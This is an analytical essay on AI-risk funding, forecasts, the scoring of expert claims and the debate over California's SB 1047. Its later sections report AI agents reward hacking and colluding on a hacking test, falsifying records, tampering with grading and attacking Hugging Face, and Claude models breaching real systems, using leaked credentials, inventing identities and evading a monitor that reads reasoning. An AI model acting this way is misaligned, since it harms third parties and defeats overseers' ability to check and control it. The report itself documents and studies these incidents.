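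A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of "logical induction", the result that MIRI had kept confidential in 2016. The anonymous reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited, and most of its advisers still leaned towards scepticism. It may have been right to give this reviewer special weight, but it did not report how many similar people it had asked, which matters because a funder that asks enough experts will usually find one who admires the work.

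### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, between the two MIRI grants, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the funder responded with a larger proposal. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy argued that most of the benefit of its grant would come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the research the money paid for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only studied risk. A close relationship would let Open Philanthropy encourage safety research and respond to events as they happened. It preferred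 this to backing a particular line of research because it considered plans for ten or more years ahead so unreliable. Relying largely on its technical advisers' views, it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its requirements.

Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties near the end of its announcement. Readers could discount the advice, but they had no independent assessment to use instead.

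| | MIRI, 2016 | OpenAI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500,000 | $30 million over three years |
| Main subject of the assessment | Quality and relevance of the research | OpenAI's likely importance and the value of a partnership |
| Outside opinion | Eight reviewers; their reviews of three papers published anonymously | Discussions with other AI laboratories and safety groups; no reviews published |
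| Ties to advisers | Christiano had collaborated with MIRI | Amodei and Christiano were employees |

The grant drew objections from within effective altruism. Ben Hoffman, a former analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, pointed out in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that $30 million was only about 3 per cent of what OpenAI eventually expected to have. He argued that OpenAI must therefore have wanted something else, and that the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he warned that OpenAI might divert money and attention from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on controlling superintelligence.

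Hoffman probably underestimated how much the cash mattered to OpenAI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. An extra $10 million a year was a lot for an organisation of that size, whatever its backers had promised for later.

Other critics complained that Open Philanthropy had judged the two grants by different standards. All four advisers who assessed MIRI either came from machine learning or favoured it as a route to safe AI. Open Philanthropy did not report giving theorists like MIRI's a similar chance to criticise OpenAI. One person replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with its approach before moving towards machine learning. Though critical of deep learning, the same person thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea, but conceded that the published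 case for it did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. Another reply was that machine-learning researchers cost more to hire than mathematicians. That may explain why OpenAI could use more money, but Open Philanthropy had said it was mainly paying for influence.

A better defence is that a research group should be judged on its research, and a board seat on whether the organisation will matter and whether a director can affect what it does. Open Philanthropy argued in detail that OpenAI would matter. It said much less about whether a director could affect what OpenAI did, and it listed whether the partnership had made any concrete difference there as a question for later.

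### How the two judgments turned out

The advisers were probably right about the practical value of MIRI's agenda. In 2016 they strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. By December 2026 all the leading AI systems used deep learning, and their rapid progress had made that scenario much more plausible than it looked in 2016. The methods companies used to shape their models' behaviour, such as training on human feedback, came from machine learning, not agent foundations. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

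Soares had expected people to build powerful AI without understanding how it reasoned, and that worry has held up better than the research it inspired. Berger and Oehlsen, writing for the same funder in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, say leading companies now openly acknowledge they do not understand how their systems work internally or how to control them reliably. The review of MIRI's papers did not test how dangerous it would be to build AI this way.

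Open Philanthropy correctly forecast that OpenAI would become important. With ChatGPT, OpenAI became one of the few companies at the frontier of AI. Amodei and Christiano had an obvious interest in recommending it, but they also knew the field from the inside, and their advice was right. A funder that rejected their advice because of where they worked would have made a worse forecast.

The board seat is harder to defend. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei were starting Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined OpenAI's board the same year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost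 her seat. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had come second to products.

Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on its board, and he may have influenced decisions that outsiders never heard about. Defenders of the grant also think OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. But when the directors used their greatest formal power and fired the chief executive, employees and investors forced them to reinstate him. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, but it seems to have overestimated how much influence a seat on a nonprofit's board would carry once billions of dollars were at stake.

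### Paying for forecasts and disagreement

Both grants depended on when transformative AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by 2036. Its own staff later wrote long reports on the question, and Ajeya Cotra's draft of September 2020 became the best known.

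Cotra started from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. She used these, together with other biological comparisons such as the computation involved in a human childhood or in the whole of evolution, to estimate how much would be needed to train a transformative system. Then she forecast when somebody could afford it. In simplified form, her model looks for the first year in which

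money available for training × computation per dollar ≥ computation required.

The amount of computation developers can buy grows as budgets rise and chips get cheaper, while the amount needed to train transformative AI shrinks as algorithms improve. Cotra weighted the different comparisons by how plausible she found them and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

Sceptics could put their own numbers into Cotra's model and see how the date moved, which is harder to do with an expert's hunch. But the answer depended heavily on which biological comparison they trusted, and the comparisons gave estimates that ranged over many orders of magnitude. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, used a much simpler method, based on how long researchers had been trying to build AGI without success, and estimated about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. In August 2022 Cotra brought her own median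 forward to about 2040, after two years of faster progress than she had expected.

The Future Fund offered to pay strangers for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed this philanthropy, and Beckstead, who had investigated MIRI, now led it. In September 2022 the fund published its estimates: a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2043, a 60 per cent chance by 2100 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, a 15 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control. It offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that moved these figures far enough. Publishing them in advance made it hard for the fund to claim later that it had already agreed with the winner. But FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and the fund never awarded the main prizes.

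Open Philanthropy launched a smaller version, the AI Worldviews Contest, in March 2023. Its two questions were how likely AGI was by 2043 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that it attracted 135 entries, six of which shared $225,000.

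| Prize | Winner | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its makers' control |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has a less than 1 per cent chance of learning by default to fake good behaviour |
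| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can supply starting estimates of the risk of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential risk |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Estimates of AI risk should allow for uncertainty about each step in the argument |

Most of the winners gave reasons to expect AGI later or to fear it less. Halperin and colleagues, for example, reasoned that people who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save. If investors expected either, real interest rates would be high, but they were not. The argument relies on the judgment of investors with money at stake, so it works only if they had thought seriously about AI.

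The judges did not endorse every conclusion, and Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research the previous December.

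Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that the institute's paper had "strongly challenged our thinking at the time", and misremembered its award as the contest's top prize. They did not say that it had changed any estimate. They did describe a change in the opposite direction from most of the winning essays. The 2016 forecast of a 10 per cent chance by 2036 had felt very bold, but now seemed accurate or even conservative because AI had advanced so fast. Neither they nor Schukraft gave the funder's probabilities before and after the contest, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $300,000 in prizes affected any grant.

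## Which of the risk claims have been settled since?

Open Philanthropy can check its 2016 forecast of transformative AI because it wrote down a definition, a probability and a year. Much of what legislators and reporters heard about AI risk had none of these. A judge can score a claim fairly only if the speaker made it on a known date before the event and gave a deadline. The wording must also be specific enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether the claim came true, and some possible outcome must count against it.

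Some famous claims fail these tests. The much-quoted figure that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They gave the period as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and a job can stay at high risk indefinitely without disappearing.

Probability words cause similar trouble. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, asked colleagues what they had meant by calling an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre avoided this problem in its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, by assigning each probability word a range on a fixed scale. "Almost certain", for example, means about 95 per cent or more. The agency also gave a two-year window and stated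 its main assumption, that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI.

Hindsight bias distorts scoring even when the wording is clear. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Ajeya Cotra, who had studied AI risk for years and helped investigate the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, called it "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but the attack may now look like something safety researchers always expected. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal how badly its own models would behave that year.

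A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told senators that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such attacks. If no attack occurs, the safeguards may be the reason, or the danger may have been smaller than Amodei thought. The best way to tell is to look for a case where nobody took the precaution, but such cases are rare.

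| Claim | Who made it, and when | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines are very unlikely within 20 years | US National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | The period ends in 2036 | Open |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall | Gary Marcus, March 2022 | AI kept improving, especially in mathematics and coding | Not borne out |
| AI systems will exploit flaws in their objectives | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016 | Agents tried to fool a test's scorer when they could not pass honestly | Borne out |
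| A capable system with the wrong objective could acquire resources, resist interference and deceive people | Stuart Russell, December 2023 | Agents used leaked credentials and invented identities, but to complete tasks people had set | Partly |
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | NCSC, January 2024 | Attackers used AI in that period, but the agency dated a marked rise to September 2026 | Partly |
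| Within two or three years AI could let many more people mount large biological attacks | Dario Amodei, July 2023 | No known attack; developers could not rule out the danger and added safeguards | Open |
| AI-made falsehoods could seriously disrupt elections over the next two years | World Economic Forum, January 2024 | No national result is known to have turned on a deepfake | Not borne out |
| The full GPT-2 model is too open to misuse to release | OpenAI, February 2019 | OpenAI released it that November, and no wave of harm followed | Not borne out |
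| Hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI will outperform them in five years, or perhaps ten | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Radiology is still a profession, and hospitals still train people for it | Not borne out |
| Police face recognition will harm black Americans disproportionately | Researchers at Georgetown Law, October 2016 | Most of the Americans known to have suffered wrongful arrest because of it are black | Borne out |
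| Existential risks are almost certain not to materialise within three years | House of Lords committee, February 2024 | The period ends in February 2027 | Open |

These are prominent claims, not a random sample of what experts said, so the number of verdicts of each kind means little.

### Would progress stall?

AI progress did not slow sharply after the magazine *Nautilus* published Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A wall could mean several things, but most readers would take it to mean that such a slowdown was coming. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In the security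 tests that Anthropic reviewed in September, single runs of its Claude models lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

A narrower version of the claim was more accurate. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from making models' initial training ever larger had levelled off. Bengio and colleagues report that larger initial training still helps, but that improvements increasingly come from work done after that stage, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Sutskever had described a real change in where progress came from, but an official who concluded that AI would stop improving would have been badly wrong.

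The National Science and Technology Council's forecast about human-level AI could still prove wrong at any time before 2036. Its advice that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy is easier to judge now, because governments need time to prepare. The EU took three years to adopt its AI law after proposing it, and most of the law's duties took effect later. A government that waits until experts agree human-level AI is close may have too little time to legislate. The Council's advice could therefore prove poor even if its forecast is correct.

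### Bias, fakes and jobs

The claims about existing harms were the easiest to settle. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown Law predicted that police face recognition would disproportionately affect African Americans. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is black, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a shoplifter. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024. A few documented cases can show that a harm exists, but they give little idea of how common it is, because many people may never learn that software led the police to them.

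OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, is a rare case in which the precaution ended and the results were visible. In February 2019 the company held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. After that, anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI's caution cannot explain why no wave of harm followed. The delay may still have helped researchers prepare to detect machine-written text. The company was right about the kind of misuse to expect from later systems. Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, though they found little systematic data on its extent.

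Before the 2024 elections, experts warned that deepfakes and other AI-made falsehoods might swing a vote, which nobody can disprove. Few said outright that deepfakes would swing a particular one. The World Economic Forum came closer to a testable claim when it ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the following two years and linked it to AI and the coming elections. Some people did try to influence votes with deepfakes. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the state's primary, which he won anyway. That December, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote because of a suspected influence campaign on TikTok, but deepfakes were not the main issue.

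Some fakes may have had effects that nobody detected, because it is difficult to prove that any message changed a result. Still, Bengio and colleagues offer one reason why AI propaganda may have disappointed its users. In experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. AI therefore makes propaganda cheaper, as Lyric Jain told the House of Lords, but if the result is only as persuasive as older propaganda, a campaign that would have failed in 2016 can still fail now.

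Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists was a forecast about both software and employment. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also consult other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Predictions that all jobs of some kind would vanish often left out whether employers, regulators and patients would let a machine do the work.

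### Cyber attacks

The two years covered by the NCSC's forecast ended on 24 January 2026. Writing at about that time, Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks, though much of that evidence came from AI companies. In a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

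The evidence for a large increase came later. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the agency's annual review, describes AI as "already beginning to reshape" the threat but still calls greater speed and scale "highly likely", which suggests that much of the increase was yet to come. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that when the review was launched on 3 November, software makers were finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which was about seven months after the window had closed (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

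The 2024 assessment also relies on an unreliable sign that attackers have harnessed AI. The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate this, but attacks can increase for other reasons, such as a war or a rise in the price of cryptocurrency. Testing the claim properly would require an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The agency did better at predicting how attackers would use the technology. It expected them to improve existing methods up to 2025 rather than invent new ones. In November 2026, it found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. A company that took the advice in 2024 and fixed its ordinary security problems would have prepared for the right kind of attack, even if the main rise came later than the agency predicted.

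### What happened at Hugging Face

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out the idea that AI systems would exploit flaws in their objectives. Its example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its cameras. Ten years later, AI agents at OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that served as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness offered no way in. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

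OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some found traces of the others there and left messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

As far as METR could tell, submitting that flag would have earned a passing score. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and expected another model to check their records for signs of cheating, a check OpenAI had not built. To defeat it, they tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack, falsify their own records and tamper with the grading. On 11 July the search spread to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in an attack on the company, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR found that agents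 joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so long, they delegated much of the reading to "often-unreliable" AI agents. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. These problems cast more doubt on the conclusions about motive than on the basic facts, since the agents under investigation left tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing.

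### Agents outside their limits

Claude models had also broken into real systems, though each worked alone. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases. In August the company found a fourth among transcripts its first scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but an error had left it connected.

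In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first thought that its models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

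It is harder to say exactly which limits the models broke, because the instructions told them to hack something without listing the systems they could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. A human security tester would have been expected to ask first.

The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found similar behaviour in its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) puts the total at 19 actions, 17 by Mythos and two by OpenAI's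 GPT-5.6 Sol. The models invented identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. But the institute's researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so counting them as 19 separate confirmations of Russell's warning would repeat the mistake of counting signatures without checking whether the signatories had reached their views independently.

All these models had instructions to hack, and at least the Claude models ran without some of their usual safeguards. Smaller incidents happened during more ordinary work. Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model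 actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company judged the real-world effects minimal.

Russell's claim that AI systems could acquire resources and deceive people now has plenty of support. His claim that they would resist interference has less. The agents at OpenAI tried to falsify their records, which comes close to resistance, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the stop may have been luck.

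Training also seems to make a difference. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real case.

### Capability, mechanism and catastrophe

An expert can be right about what AI will be able to do, about a way it will go wrong, or about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Being right about one is limited evidence of being right about the others. For example, someone who predicted in 2016 that progress would be fast might have expected the new systems to follow instructions, and someone who predicted that AI would exploit loopholes in its objectives might have expected developers to notice and correct this long before it could harm anyone.

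The new evidence matters more for some steps of Andrew Ng's extinction estimate than for others. The incidents provide little direct support for the first step, in which a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the task, and the agents at OpenAI appear to have been trying to get a passing score.

The incidents cast more doubt on his second step, his estimate of a less than 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems would fail to notice or stop a rogue one. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined the attack, though none was assigned to police the others. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but monitors that reviewed a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos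 5 case, because the reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. Ng's figure could still be right for a well-designed set of monitors, but we can't assume it holds for AI systems in general. His third step, that the rogue system would obtain the means to kill everyone, remains untested.

Nor does the absence of a catastrophe settle much. Suppose that in December 2023 one expert put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of 2100 at 20 per cent, spread evenly over the 77 years, while another put it at zero. The first expert expected a chance of only about 0.8 per cent in the first three years. Three years without extinction therefore had a probability of 99.2 per cent on the first view and 100 per cent on the second. By Bayes's rule, they favour the second expert by a factor of

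1 / 0.992 ≈ 1.008.

The absence of a catastrophe so far changes the odds between the two experts by less than 1 per cent. Only someone who had predicted a high chance of catastrophe by 2026 would lose much credibility. So nobody can yet judge the probabilities that Senator Schumer's guests gave him, whether zero or in the double digits. The House of Lords committee's three-year forecast will probably prove correct when the period ends in February 2027, but most of the experts who worried about extinction did not expect it by then either.

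## Did scientific credentials go with accuracy?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". Field cites a post in which LeCun put the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent. LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers would learn to give AI systems safe objectives as they built them. Hinton and Bengio thought nobody yet knew how to give AI systems such objectives.

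An official who relied only on the Turing Award would have found two winners, Hinton and Bengio, warning about extinction and one, LeCun, disagreeing. But the three were hardly independent, since LeCun had worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and Bengio had worked alongside LeCun at Bell Labs. Hinton had also held the prize for years before he began to warn about extinction. Because he had the same credentials before and after he changed his mind, they are weak evidence for either view.

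Both sides of this split made claims that have since proved wrong. Hinton was wrong about radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, even if it were "GPT-5000". Within about a year OpenAI's models could answer questions of this kind. LeCun had chosen the example as something text could not teach, though he could reply that a right answer does not prove understanding. Both men knew deep learning as well as anyone, but Hinton expected too much of it in radiology and LeCun expected too little of models trained on text.

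### Eminent scientists for and against a bill

California's legislators faced the same split in 2024. In February, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to test for dangerous capabilities, as TIME reported, and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

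On 7 August the bill gained support from Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and two of the three Turing Award winners, Bengio and Hinton. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that no company would need a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model. The third winner, LeCun, opposed the bill, as did Andrew Ng.

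The bill's most influential scientific opponent was probably Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had led the creation of ImageNet, the labelled image collection that helped start the deep learning boom. In an article in *Fortune* that August, Li argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models. She also thought the shutdown duty would discourage companies from publishing models that universities relied on. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that he had "enormous respect" for Li's science but disagreed with her about the bill.

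Much of this argument lay outside computer science. The wording of the bill determined whether the shutdown duty covered a copy that a stranger had downloaded, and a lawyer could interpret that better than any of these scientists. Whether the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from sharing their models was a question about business. The signatories' credentials were most relevant to the claim that the next generation of models could be dangerous, but Li did not centre her case on that claim.

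Both camps nevertheless used eminence as an argument. In his reply to the veto, on the California State Senate website, Wiener pointed out that the two most-cited AI researchers of all time, the "Godfathers of AI", supported the bill. Supporters also collected signatures from people at the leading AI companies for a statement warning that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories included Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, and Hinton again, so anyone adding up endorsements would have counted Hinton twice. OpenAI opposed the bill. Opponents also signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto a bill "fraught with unintended consequences".

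Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September without saying that the worried scientists were wrong. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024), he accepted a duty to protect Californians from "potentially catastrophic risks". On the same day he signed a law requiring the state's emergency office to assess AI threats to infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. He objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size, applying strict standards to a large model doing something trivial and none to a small one making critical decisions. He feared this would give the public a "false sense of security".

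The announcement also named three people to help the state design a better approach. It listed Li first and called her the "godmother of AI". The others were Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All three were distinguished, but Newsom named none of the four professors who had written in favour of the bill, who were also distinguished.

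### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom had asked the advisers for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most capable models and their risks, a narrower task than ruling on extinction. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). They judged the evidence for the most extreme risks inconclusive but argued that lawmakers should not wait for a disaster before acting. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents.

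Wiener put several of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care. In a statement released by the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles of their report.

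Someone who sorted the experts into two camps in August 2024 would probably not have expected Li, who opposed SB 1047, to help produce a law on catastrophic risk a year later. She had objected to particular duties in the bill, and her article gave little indication of which other duties she would accept.

The supporters' warning about cyber attacks looks more justified after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and Claude models in 2026. The most serious of these incidents involved expensive models of the kind SB 1047 covered, which weakens Newsom's objection to regulating by size. But the companies that make such models also search their own records and publish what they find, while a small developer's accidents might never become public. SB 1047 might not have prevented these attacks, because the damage so far is well below the bill's threshold for a disaster. Li's prediction that the bill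 would harm research is untested because Newsom vetoed it.

### What thousands of researchers expected

Prizes go to only a few people. To find out what scientists with more ordinary credentials thought, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the first three rounds of the survey.

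| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome | 5% | 5–10%, depending on the question | 5–10%, depending on the question |

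Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues got a similar date from a survey in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when she answered critics of the method in *FAQ*.

The dates in these surveys depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, the date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Half the respondents estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half estimated its probability by a given year. For human-level AI, the even-odds date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally, so the headline date of 2047 partly reflects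 that choice.

Wording also affected the answers about extinction. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, but the median estimate was 10 per cent for the second and 5 per cent for the first. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

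Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were nearly a million times lower if they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, and argues that people who mean one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent rather than 5. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that many researchers see a real risk, but it doesn't make 5 per cent a precise measurement.

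In the surveys, Grace and colleagues found that neither a researcher's citation count nor their years in the field significantly affected when they expected human-level AI. Researchers in universities and in companies both gave a median probability of extinction of 5 per cent. An official who consulted only the most-cited researchers would therefore have heard roughly the same average date for human-level AI as one who consulted everyone. Individual forecasts from the most-cited researchers could still be more accurate, if they cluster more closely around the true date, but nobody can check that before the date arrives.

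### Who answered the surveys?

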